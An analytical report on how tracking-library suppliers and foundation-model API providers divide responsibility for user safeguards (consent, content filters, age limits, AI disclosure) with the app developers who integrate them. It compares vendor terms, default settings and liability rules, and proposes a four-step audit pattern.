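# Who applies the safeguards? Tracking libraries, foundation models and the app developers who build on them

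## Tracking libraries, model APIs and the pattern to test for

Most apps contain components that their developers did not write. A company that wants advertising in its game, or a chatbot in its banking app, usually builds in a component made by another company, the *supplier*. The company that builds the component into a product, typically an app developer, is the *integrator*. The *end user* uses the app but has no contract with the supplier about the component and may never have heard of it.

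A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents or limits harm to end users, such as a consent screen, a content filter, an age check, a disclosure or monitoring. When two companies each make part of a product, each can leave the safeguard to the other. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *A Fait Accompli?*, found this with the code that tracks people across mobile apps. Most suppliers of the code expected app developers to obtain users' consent but did little to ensure that they did, and most apps never asked. The gap has lasted, with *Bad Diagnosis* (2026) reporting a consent request at launch in only 7% of the 3,599 medical apps it studied, though an app that collects no data has no need to ask.

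Like tracking companies, companies that supply AI models to app developers reach end users through the developers' apps. Do they treat safety filters, age limits, disclosures and control of use the way tracking companies treat consent?

### What a tracking library does when an app opens

A software development kit (SDK) is ready-made code that a developer adds to an app instead of writing their own. A *tracking library* is an SDK that sends data on an app's users to another company for advertising or analytics (statistics on how people use the app). Developers add these libraries to earn advertising income and to learn which features keep people coming back. In *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies*, Gori Savellini, Squartini and Riccaboni (2026) searched the code of 99,722 Android apps for known tracking SDKs and found 246, which they traced to 197 suppliers.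 A single supplier may therefore receive data from thousands of otherwise unrelated apps.

*Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (Binns, 2022) defines tracking, following a web standards group, as collecting data on a person's activity across several contexts and using it outside the context it came from. By this definition, an advertising company is tracking when it connects a customer's visit to a bookshop's app with the same customer's searches elsewhere, but the bookshop is not tracking when it remembers what the customer looked at in its own app. To connect the two activities, the advertising company needs an identifier that appears in both places. On Android phones it can use the advertising ID, a code unique to the device that apps can read unless the user has deleted it.

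In the first seconds after the end user opens an app, the tracking library typically starts, connects to its supplier's server and reports that it is running. The campaign group Privacy International recorded such traffic from 34 popular Android apps between August and December 2018. According to its report *How Apps on Android Share Data with Facebook*, at least 61% of them sent data to Facebook the moment they opened, whether or not the person had a Facebook account. The first messages were short notices such as "App installed" and "SDK Initialized", together with the advertising ID. Each app sends very little data this way, but when a prayer app, a period tracker and a job-search app all send the same ID, the recipient can make a fair guess at the person's religion, sex and employment.

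All this can happen before the end user has read anything on the screen, even in apps that ask for consent. In *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID*, Morel, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested popular Android apps that use the advertising industry's standard consent framework. Of the apps whose traffic they monitored around the consent banner, 55.3% shared the advertising ID before anyone had interacted with the banner.

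The phone's permission settings do not help much here. Android grants permissions to an app as a whole, as Binns explains, so a person who lets a maps app use their location also lets every library inside it do so. Users cannot allow the integrator access but refuse the supplier unless the integrator builds that option.

### Why the law requires consent first

Two EU laws apply, and the UK has its own version of each. Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the device, a company needs a person's consent to store information on their phone or read information already there, unless it does so purely to transmit a communication or because a service the person has requested strictly needs it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data, places most duties on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process the data (two parties who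 decide together are *joint controllers*). A controller must have one of six lawful grounds for processing. Kollnig and colleagues argue that only two are realistic for tracking in apps, namely consent and the company's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the person's interests. Large-scale tracking that people barely notice is hard to justify on the second ground. Consent is required in any case, because the ePrivacy Directive takes precedence as the more specific law and a game does not need an advertising ID to run. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must come before the data flow, so a banner that appears after the library has sent its first message is too late.

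The rule has loosened slightly. UK changes that took effect on 5 February 2026 widened the list of cases in which a company needs no consent, according to Mondaq's *New exceptions for non-intrusive cookies*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, now recognises five. The new exception that matters most for apps covers aggregate statistics that a company gathers only to improve its own service. An outside analytics company may gather them, but only on the integrator's behalf and not for its own purposes. The ICO's *What are the exceptions?* states that none of the five covers advertising, or tracking across sites and devices. The regulator is reviewing the advertising rule separately, according to its *Final storage and access technologies guidance published* (2026). In the EU, member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 that would free some audience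 and advertising measurement from consent. The European Parliament had no position of its own at that point, as Rijo reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), so Article 5(3) still applies.

### How an app uses a foundation model

A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained for general use. It can support many different products, such as a homework helper, a customer-service desk or a companion character. An integrator can use a foundation model through a *model API*, a paid online connection to a model running on the supplier's computers.

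When an end user types a question into an app, the integrator's software sends the supplier a request containing the question, the name of the model, any instructions or settings the integrator has chosen, and a key that identifies the integrator's account. The supplier's computers run the model and return an answer, which the app displays. The sample request in *Safety settings*, a page of Google's documentation for its Gemini models, is a few lines of code with a model name, a line of input and one optional safety setting.

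A tracking library takes data from the end user's phone without the end user doing anything, whereas a model API receives only what the app sends, and much of the possible harm lies in the reply, such as sexual content for a twelve-year-old or encouragement to someone thinking of suicide. Every exchange also passes through the supplier, which can inspect a request, refuse it, or close the account that sent it. But the supplier may not be able to tell from the request alone who is typing, how old they are, or what the app has told them about what they are talking to.

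Anyone can download an *open-weight model*, run it on their own machines and train it further, which can undo some of the supplier's training. The supplier receives no requests, so it cannot see how the model is used, block a request or cut off an integrator who misuses the model. In this respect a tracking library is closer to an API, because its code keeps sending data to the supplier's server even though it runs on somebody else's device. The supplier can then ask how the app obtained that data.

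### The layers of safeguards

A model-based app can have safeguards at several layers, and the two companies control different ones.

| Layer | Who controls it | Through a model API | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse or take care with harmful requests | Supplier | Always present | Present in the files, but the integrator can weaken it |
| Filters that the supplier always runs | Supplier | Check every request | Absent unless whoever runs the model adds some |
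| Adjustable filters | Supplier builds them, integrator sets them | Depends on the default | Absent unless whoever runs the model adds some |
| Written instructions to the model | Integrator | Absent until the integrator writes them | The same |
| Age checks and disclosures in the app | Integrator | Absent until the integrator builds them | The same |
| Monitoring of use | Both | Supplier can watch an account's traffic, integrator its own app | Integrator only |

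Google's documentation describes two layers of safeguards for Gemini. Every Gemini model comes with protections against severe harms that the integrator cannot switch off. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples. The second layer, the *adjustable filters*, is separate from the model. These filters are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and they rate both the end user's input and the model's reply for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The ratings are negligible, low, medium and high, and the integrator chooses the level at which blocking starts. The strictest setting allows only content rated negligible.

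Google sets these filters to "Off" by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so they block nothing unless the integrator turns them on. Google says these models are safe enough without the filters for most uses. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives the same default for its business platform. The model's training and fixed protections still apply when the filters are off. Users have much less protection when a tracking library starts without a consent screen, because the only safeguards left are whatever limits the phone's operating system imposes.

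The model receives the integrator's written instructions, which Google calls system instructions, before anything the end user types. A maths tutoring app for children might use them to restrict the model to fractions. Google advises developers to use both these instructions and the filters. It also tells developers who loosen the filters to keep their app compliant with its Prohibited Use Policy. This is a *usage policy*, a supplier's rules on what people may use its component for and what integrators must do.

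### The pattern as four claims

Kollnig and colleagues' findings about tracking companies divide into four claims, and an auditor can check each one separately for any supplier and safeguard.

1. **The supplier acknowledges a duty.** Somewhere in its public documents it accepts that end users need a particular protection, such as a request for consent or a minimum age.
2. **It assigns the duty to the integrator by contract.** The terms of service or the usage policy make the integrator responsible.
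3. **It ships a default that does not perform the duty.** The *default* is what the component does when the integrator changes no setting.
4. **It does not verify that anyone performs the duty.** Verification could take the form of *vetting* (checks on who an integrator is and what it plans to build), audits of finished apps, or monitoring with consequences.

The first three claims all held for Facebook's tracking library in 2018. Facebook held app developers solely responsible for having the legal right to share people's data, but the library sent data automatically as soon as the app started. From 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, developers filed complaints that this happened before they could ask anyone for consent. Thirty-five days later, Facebook released an option to delay sending the data, but only in new versions of the library. Until then, Facebook told Privacy International,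 developers could turn off the automatic reports except for the signal that the library had started. So a careful developer who kept the library could not fully carry out their duty using its settings. Privacy International did not examine whether Facebook checked on developers, so the fourth claim remains open in this case.

A supplier fits the pattern only if all four claims are true. A supplier that hands over a duty and then checks on it has delegated the work, which is ordinary business. If the default already performs the duty, an integrator who forgets about it does little damage. The third claim needs care with models, because suppliers cannot apply some safeguards themselves. A company that only answers API requests cannot put a notice on the screen of an app it did not build, so its default will fail to perform that duty however conscientious the company is. The test then depends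 mainly on whether the company verifies that the app developer shows the notice. The same supplier may fit the pattern for age checks but not for weapons safeguards.

For that reason the checks start with the duties. In order, they are:

1. List the duties and work out which company is able to carry out each one.
2. Read the supplier's terms and then its setup guide, and see whether a developer who follows the guide would learn of the duties in the terms.
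3. Build the component into a bare test app, configure nothing, and record what it does.
4. Measure what integrators do in finished apps.
5. Look for evidence that the supplier verifies anything.
6. Find out who is liable for what a tracking library collects, including whether supplier and integrator are joint controllers.
7. Find out who is liable when an app built on a model causes harm. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses a system under its own authority.
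8. Decide where each duty ought to sit.

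## Listing the duties and who is able to carry them out

Because a supplier cannot apply every safeguard itself, the first check is to list the duties and ask five questions about each:

- Who knows the context, such as what the app is for and how old its users are?
- Who can change what the component does?
- Who sees the problem when it happens?
- Who meets the end user, and so can ask or tell them something?
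- Who profits if nobody carries out the duty?

The question about profit matters because a company that is able to act may have a reason not to.

### What each kind of supplier controls

A tracking company writes the library, so it decides what the library collects and whether it waits for a signal before sending anything. It also receives the data and can tell which apps the data come from. But it cannot see what the app shows the end user, and it does not know whether the user has agreed unless the app passes the answer on. An advertising company earns more from people it can recognise across apps, so it loses income each time someone refuses. The app developer shares in the advertising income and so has the same reason not to ask. Refusals reduce income less for a supplier that sells analytics for a fee.

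A company that sells a model API earns its money by charging the integrator for the requests the app sends. Since every request passes through its machines, it has more control than a tracking company over what reaches the end user, and its contracts add to that control. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) report in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that suppliers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will, while disclaiming legal accountability for the results of its use.

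The API supplier has less reason than a tracking company to skip safeguards, because it does not need to know who the end user is and earns as much from a harmless answer as from a harmful one. It still has some reason to skip them, because a filter that blocks too much annoys paying customers, and a companion app that keeps teenagers talking for hours sends a lot of paid requests.

The difference in incentive shrinks if the API supplier keeps what end users type and trains on it, because the supplier then gains from their data much as a tracking company does. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2023 that suppliers refined their models with customers' input data, which lowered their development costs. Suppliers write the terms that govern this use and can change them, so the 2023 account can't settle what happens in an app running today. An auditor has to read the current terms for the integrator's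 type of account and note how long the supplier keeps requests, whether it trains on them, and whether the integrator has to opt in or opt out. Retention alone proves little, because a supplier that deletes every request at once protects privacy but has no record to examine when someone reports abuse.

The supplier of an open-weight model gives up nearly all of this control when it publishes the files. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* points out that the supplier then cannot effectively withdraw even the systems that others have built on the model. The guidance, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop, puts much of the supplier's work before release, when it can filter the training data, have testers retrain the model to find out how badly it can behave, or offer it only through an API for a while. After release, the supplier can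 still publish advice and filtering tools, and sue over licence breaches.

An integrator may also pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model. Partnership on AI notes that such a host can monitor use much as an app developer can. An auditor should therefore find out who runs the model, as well as who made it, for duties that depend on seeing requests.

### The duty table

The table has no column for who deals with the end user, because the integrator does in every case. Child-directed settings mark an app's users as children, so that the tracking library's supplier can limit what it collects or how it uses the data.

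| Duty | Who knows the context | Who can change the behaviour | Who sees it happen | Who profits if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker: consent before data flow | Integrator | Both: supplier can make the library wait, integrator can ask | Supplier sees the data, integrator sees the answer | Both |
| Tracker: disclosure of who gets the data | Supplier knows the uses, integrator knows the app | Integrator, with the supplier's information | Integrator, or anyone who opens the app | Both |
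| Tracker: child-directed settings | Integrator | Both: supplier builds the setting, integrator turns it on | Supplier sees whether the setting is on | Both |
| Tracker: limits on data collected | Both | Mainly supplier | Supplier | Mainly supplier |
| Model: filtering | Integrator knows the audience, supplier knows the model's weak points | Both | Both | Either, if blocked replies drive customers away |
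| Model: age limits | Integrator | Integrator; supplier can only guess ages from the text | Integrator | Both, through more users and more requests |
| Model: telling people it is an AI | Integrator | Integrator; supplier can train the model not to deny it | Integrator | Mainly integrator |
| Model: restricting uses | Integrator | Both | Supplier sees the requests, integrator sees the whole product | Both |
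| Model: monitoring | Integrator within its app, supplier across accounts | Both | Both | Both, by saving the cost |

The model rows describe models offered through an API. For an open-weight model, "supplier" in those rows has to mean whoever runs the model, which may be a hosting company or the integrator itself.

Almost every consideration favours making app developers responsible for setting age limits and telling people they are talking to an AI, so a model supplier can fairly leave both duties to them if it follows up. A tracking company can't use the same defence when its library starts sending data before the consent screen appears, because it wrote the code that decides when to start. Responsibility for filtering is harder to assign, because the model supplier and the app developer each know something the other needs.

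### Placing a duty where prevention is cheapest

The American law and economics scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that when either of two parties could prevent a harm, liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", as Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*. He wanted this rule to replace inquiries into fault and to reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention.

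For consent, the rule splits the work between the supplier and the developer. The supplier can make its library wait for consent with one change, which reaches every app that installs the new version. Otherwise thousands of developers would each have to discover the problem and write their own delay. But only the developer can show users the consent request.

With foundation models, the rule sometimes clearly assigns the duty to the integrator. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a securities firm using a generic AI model is better placed than the model's developer to prevent breaches of securities law, partly because the firm can have a dedicated compliance team.

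*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) sets out when the rule picks a single party. Let *x* be what one party spends on care, *y* what the other spends, and *l*(*x*, *y*) the expected loss from accidents. The best outcome for society minimizes *l*(*x*, *y*) + *x* + *y*. If the two kinds of care are perfect substitutes, one party should spend nothing, because a second precaution would be wasted. Having the library wait for consent and having the app delay starting the library are close to perfect substitutes.

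If the two kinds of care are complements, each makes the other more effective, so both parties should usually take some care. A companion app, for example, needs a model that recognises talk of suicide and a developer who has decided what the app does next. Neither is much use alone, so looking for a single cheapest avoider would be a mistake.

The rule can fail even when one party's care can fully replace the other's. If neither party knows which of them a court would find able to avoid the accident at lower cost, care by one lowers the expected liability of both. Each then has a reason to leave precautions to the other, and Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that together they take too little care. Fines for breaking a rule of conduct avoid this problem because the violator pays even if no accident follows.

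Their analysis concerns parties who cannot bargain beforehand, such as two drivers about to collide. A supplier and an integrator have a contract, so they could agree on who does what. But according to Cobbe and colleagues, the supplier typically offers standard terms that a small customer can only accept or reject. The contract may therefore give the duty to the weaker party rather than to the one who can perform it more cheaply.

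### What the integrator knows and what it cannot see

The best argument for placing duties on the downstream integrator is that nobody else knows what the product is for. A clinic's app and a seven-year-old's reading tutor may send the supplier the same question about sexual health, but a frank answer is right only for the clinic. If the supplier filtered out such answers to protect the child, the clinic's users would lose them too. The supplier also has too many customers to study each one closely. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

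The reply is that the app developer cannot see the faults it inherits. Cobbe and colleagues point out that if a face-recognition service works poorly for some groups of people, so does every app that relies on it. The developer may learn of the fault only when something odd happens, and even then may be unable to tell whether the cause lies in the model, in another service or in its own code. The supplier may also have updated the model in the meantime.

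An integrator can also damage a safeguard without noticing. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which further training on harmless, commonly used data weakened models' safety training, even in models available only through an API. They expect regulators will need to make upstream developers, who supply the models, reduce the risks of such changes. They argue that direct duties on downstream developers may also be justified where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Their proposals cover only companies that modify a model.

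Better information would help both sides, but companies have reasons to withhold it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that knowledge of risks stays with individual companies in the chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria resemble the questions behind the duty table but omit who profits.

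Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the risks reliably, and risk management is arguably the wrong approach.

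That conclusion seems too strong for a homework app that sends questions to a single model API. There the two companies know most of what matters between them and mainly need to tell each other. It is more convincing for products that combine several services, because a harm can then come from the combination. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a workplace mental health chatbot:

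1. An employee types that they are feeling overwhelmed.
2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
3. An outside AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis.
4. An open-weight model writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the employer ends up with a formal report on someone who was briefly stressed.

Each component could pass its own test and the product would still do this. The example is invented, so it shows how effects can compound but not how often they do. The duty table therefore has to include a test of the whole finished product, which only the integrator is in a position to run. The integrator will still need its suppliers' help to explain a failure. An auditor will often have to work out who those suppliers are, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about the relationships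 between companies in these chains.

People who work in the chain often expect somebody else to deal with the harm. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. One built machine translation demos on an open-source framework. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, which he had not written. He expected the next engineer to know about biased translations, and he thought the client who put the service into use was ultimately responsible. The interviewers did not think he was making excuses. The sample is small and came partly from existing contacts, so it cannot show how common this attitude is.

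A harmed end user may find nobody who accepts the complaint. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another and poor records make it hard to trace where things went wrong.

### How a duty on one company changes what the other does

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to identify as precisely as they can the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. But a rule aimed at one company can also change how much another invests in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between a model supplier and an integrator. The supplier first brings the technology to some level of safety, and the integrator can then raise it. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two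 companies share. Each pays for the safety it adds, and its cost rises with the square of the amount added.

A small example using their basic equations shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety earns 4, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of what it adds. Without a rule, each company adds 1 unit, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The product has a safety level of 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

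Now a regulator requires the integrator alone to reach a level of 1.9. The supplier can leave all the work to the integrator. This costs the integrator 3.61 out of an income of 3.8, so it still makes a small profit and stays in the market. The supplier's profit rises from 3 to 3.8, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

The danger comes from weak rules, which set minimums no higher than the companies would have reached anyway. Laufer and colleagues also find that well-chosen minimums for both companies can make the product safer than no rule or a rule for only one, because each can invest knowing that the other must too. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, one of the three argues that debates about which single actor is best placed to prevent a harm miss the point, but cautions that the game does not measure the effect of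 any existing law.

The backfiring result requires a supplier that would invest in safety without being forced to. Companies that train their models to refuse dangerous requests fit this description reasonably well, and they could do less of that training if the law made only app developers responsible. Tracking companies fit it much less well because consent reduces their income. They have little voluntary safety work to cut back, and a duty that falls only on app developers gives them no reason to start.

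## Reading the terms and the setup guide

The second check is to compare a component's setup guide with the supplier's terms. App developers usually work from the guide when they add a component, but the supplier's requirements may be in another document, such as the contract or a privacy policy. A developer can therefore have a binding duty without knowing about it.

### What 13 tracking companies told developers about consent

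Kollnig and colleagues read the step-by-step guide, the privacy policy and any other documentation the supplier had published for each of the 13 most common tracking libraries on Android. They took the perspective of a developer who is willing to follow any explicit instruction, knows little about data protection law and stops reading once the library works.

Eleven of the 13 suppliers expected the app to obtain consent from users in the EU and UK. Three libraries handled consent themselves by default, and three other suppliers mentioned it in their step-by-step guides. At least six suppliers required consent but neither handled it by default nor mentioned it in the guide. The table shows seven of the 13 suppliers, with the share of apps in which Exodus Privacy, a project that scans Android apps for trackers, found each library.

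| Tracking library | Share of apps | Expects the app to obtain consent | Handles consent by default | Mentions consent in the setup guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Analytics | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| Google AdMob | 45% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google Crashlytics | 29% | Yes | No | No |
| Facebook App Events | 20% | Yes | No | No |
| Facebook Ads | 14% | Yes | Yes, with a catch | No |
| Unity Ads | 8% | Yes | Yes | No |
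| AppsFlyer | 5% | No information found | No | Yes |

Some of the favourable entries are generous. Facebook Ads showed adverts only to people who used the Facebook app and had personalised advertising switched on in their Facebook account, but Facebook had switched that setting on for everyone. That leaves two libraries, Unity Ads and Twitter's MoPub, that put a consent request on the screen without any work by the developer. Google AdMob's guide mentioned consent, but only among "examples of actions that might be needed" before the library starts, which doesn't tell developers whether their own app needs it.

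Developers also had trouble finding out whether the law applied to them. The ePrivacy Directive applies when a library stores or reads information on the phone, but Kollnig and colleagues found no statement of whether six of the 13 libraries did so. AppsFlyer noted in its documentation that mobile apps have no cookies, which is true but legally irrelevant, because the directive covers any information on the device.

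Every supplier except Google Tag Manager had published compliance guidance. It took an average of 1.56 clicks to reach, excluding the three libraries that handled consent by default. The guidance was harder to read than the setup guides, scoring 41.8 against 50.6 on the Flesch scale, where 100 is very easy and 0 very difficult. Three suppliers linked to pages that were missing or out of date, though Facebook and Flurry repaired their links while the paper was under review.

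An average of 1.56 clicks is a small obstacle. A bigger one is that a developer whose library already works has no reason to click. Facebook's route to its GDPR guide also went through a page called "Best Practices", which makes a legal requirement look optional.

### Sample code that contradicts the advice

Developers copy sample code as well as read instructions, so an auditor should check the samples too. For *Developers Are Responsible* (Tahaei and Vaniea, 2021), a privacy researcher and an experienced Android developer spent 15.5 hours in August 2020 working through the guides of four advertising networks, run by Google, Amazon, Facebook and Twitter. The developer, called Abi in the paper, had written more than 40 apps but had never used an advertising network. The pair started with a web search, as developers tend to, and tried to add full-screen adverts to an imaginary app.

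Facebook's setup guides contained no privacy information. Amazon kept nearly all of its privacy information on a page of frequently asked questions, which developers could skip and still have working adverts. Amazon told developers that it was up to them to determine what California's privacy law meant for their integration, and gave them little help. Twitter's MoPub was the exception, because its library detected users in the EU and showed them a consent request without the developer doing anything.

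In several places, the sample code contradicted the written guidance. Google's network could load adverts from partner networks. For two of these partners, Google told developers that they had to obtain the user's consent, but supplied sample code reporting that the user had already given it. Amazon's sample code marked the California privacy signal "not applicable" and switched location tracking on. A developer who pasted in either sample would have a working app and might never notice the problem.

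The account settings also steered developers towards weaker protections. When the pair tried to lower the maximum content rating of adverts from "mature audiences" to "parental guidance", Google displayed a red box with an estimate that revenue would fall by 31% to 64%. Google's tool for building consent screens offered two nearly identical designs, and the first had no button for refusing consent.

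This was one developer's experience of four networks six years ago, and the pair did not read the legal terms. But the result fits what developers have told researchers. Mhaidli, Zou and Schaub (2019) found in *We Can't Live Without Them!* that developers working alone or in small companies mostly keep an advertising network's default configuration. These developers thought they were unable to deal with the risks to users and were not responsible for them, although the networks' documentation assigned that responsibility to developers.

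### Apps that children and teenagers use

Google, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) are three of the large model suppliers. Each offers a model API and makes the integrator responsible for protecting minors, though their requirements differ.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, forbids developers from using the API in any app that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18. A maths tutor for ten-year-olds would break this rule however carefully the developer filtered the replies. The 2024 version of the terms contained nearly identical wording.

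The words "likely to be accessed" extend the ban well beyond children's products. Teenagers use general homework helpers, games and chat apps, so a developer of any of these has to keep teenagers out or choose another supplier. The terms do not specify an age check or any other way of keeping them out.

OpenAI permits apps for minors but restricts what they may do. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI bars customers from letting minors use the service without a parent's or guardian's consent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, add a list of things that nobody may use the service for. They include:

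- exposing minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content
- promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise to them
- shaming their bodies
- promoting dangerous challenges or age-restricted goods to them
- sexual or violent roleplay with them

The company also offers developers some help in meeting these rules. In March 2026 it released safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts that developers can build into their own protections. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), these cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. The policies provide ready-made text for almost every item on the list of bans, but developers have to know that it exists and add it themselves. OpenAI presents the texts as a starting point and does not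 guarantee that they make an app safe for teenagers. It also describes parental controls and age prediction as product-level safeguards, so an auditor should not assume that an app using the API inherits them from ChatGPT.

Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults but lets other companies build products for minors on the same models. Its *Usage Policy* requires these companies to follow additional guidelines in a separate help article, which lists four measures: age verification, content filtering, monitoring, and guidance for young users on safe use. Anthropic may also provide written child-safety instructions for the model, which the developer is supposed to add.

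It is difficult to tell how much of this is compulsory. The policy uses the words "must comply", but the help article says organisations "should implement" measures that "may include" the four on the list, and later calls them "recommendations". If an organisation has a high rate of violations and has not adopted the measures, Anthropic "may ask" it to do so, and can suspend the account if it refuses or the violations continue. The only safeguard inside the app that the article requires unconditionally is telling users they are interacting with an AI. A developer with no age check could reasonably believe they were complying until Anthropic wrote to them.

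Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* has the same ambiguity. It mentions safeguards that Anthropic "requires" for this audience and, in the next sentence, "a range of possible measures". Anthropic says it leaves the choice open because the developer controls the product's design and its users, and so is best placed to deal with its risks. That is a good reason to let developers choose the measures, since a school with a list of its pupils needs a different age check from a public chat app. It doesn't explain why having some age check should be optional.

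Google's ban is the clearest of the three rules, and a buyer can tell from an app's marketing whether it is aimed at children. But if an app attracts teenagers anyway, the ban tells its developer only not to have them as users. That gives the developer a reason to avoid finding out how old users are. OpenAI and Anthropic give the developer something useful to do, but their rules are harder to check from outside.

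### Advice, decisions and human review

All three suppliers restrict the use of their models where a mistake could harm someone's health, housing or finances, but their restrictions differ. Suppose, for example, that a letting agency wants software that reads rental applications and ranks the applicants.

Anthropic lists ranking rental applications as a high-risk use. A qualified person with the authority to change the ranking must review it before the agency acts on it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to judge the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one. The agency must also tell each applicant that it used AI. Some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim, don't need human review, but approving a tenant is not one of them.

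OpenAI prohibits automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and these areas include housing. Its usage policies do not define who must do the review or what it must involve, and they do not require the agency to tell the applicants. An employee who clicks "approve" on every ranking might satisfy this wording but would not satisfy Anthropic's, which requires a meaningful review. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a review was meaningful.

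An earlier version of Anthropic's policy applied the high-risk requirements only where the model's output reached consumers, and exempted dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses the model to make a high-risk recommendation, so a developer who learned the rules from the earlier version could be in breach without having changed anything.

Chatbots that give advice are harder to fit into these rules than software that supports a decision. Under Anthropic's policy, explaining what the law says about eviction is general information and needs no review. Advising a particular tenant on their rights is legal advice, and a qualified person must review it before the tenant sees it. An end user can move from one to the other in a single follow-up question. A lawyer can't review a reply that the chatbot sends within seconds, so the developer has to stop it from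 answering the second question or route that question to a person, which the policy implies but doesn't describe.

Mental health apps face the same difficulty. Anthropic exempts "wellness content", such as education on sleep and stress, from its review requirement, but counts assessing or treating a mental health condition as medical advice. A developer who calls a product a wellness companion avoids the requirement only if conversations stay within that description, which depends largely on what end users talk about.

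Google again has a ban, this time on using the Gemini API in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. OpenAI's position on medicine is spread across two documents. Its usage policies allow an AI tool to give tailored advice that requires a licence if a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. A clinic's developer who read only the usage policies would probably think the project was allowed, but the service terms raise enough doubt that they would want legal advice.

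### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Anthropic's general disclosure rule requires every chatbot or agent that communicates directly with outside users to disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The developer does not have to name Anthropic or the model, so end users don't learn which company receives their words, which is the main thing a tracking disclosure has to tell them.

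OpenAI's usage policies prohibit deceit and impersonation, and developers may not imply that an AI holds professional credentials. The policies have no general rule requiring a chatbot to identify itself as an AI. OpenAI's service terms do require disclosure for one voice feature. Customers who use it to create synthetic voices must make clear that the speech is AI-generated and must require their own users to do the same. Google's Additional Terms have no disclosure rule of their own, but they require developers to follow the Prohibited Use Policy and applicable law.

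If a supplier has no rule requiring a protection and has never accepted that end users need it, the supplier does not fit the pattern for that duty, because the first of the four claims is false. Its users may still be worse off than those of a supplier that does fit. An auditor should record "not required" separately from "required but not applied", because a high count of the second may only mean that a supplier has written more rules.

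### Who answers for what the model produces

The contracts are similar on this point. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate and appropriate. The customer also agrees to indemnify OpenAI, which means paying its damages and legal costs if someone sues it over the customer's app. The agreement limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but the limit does not apply to the indemnity. A small developer who spends a few hundred dollars a month on requests could therefore owe far more than the business is worth. The later section on liability discusses whether such terms hold up when an end user is harmed.

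In return, OpenAI promises to cover API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. The service terms withdraw this cover if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant filtering or safety feature, so a developer who never turned on an optional filter could lose it along with one who deliberately switched the filter off. This gives developers a financial reason to use the safeguards, which Kollnig and colleagues did not report for any tracking company. However, the condition applies only to intellectual property cover, and developers have no comparable incentive to protect a distressed teenager.

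Google makes developers responsible for choosing "the necessary and appropriate safety settings" for their use, and says that apps with "less restrictive" settings may be subject to its review and approval. The review condition is hard to reconcile with the default described earlier, because the adjustable filters for current Gemini models are already off, which is the least restrictive setting. Read literally, the condition could expose every developer who keeps the default to a review, though Google doesn't say it intends this.

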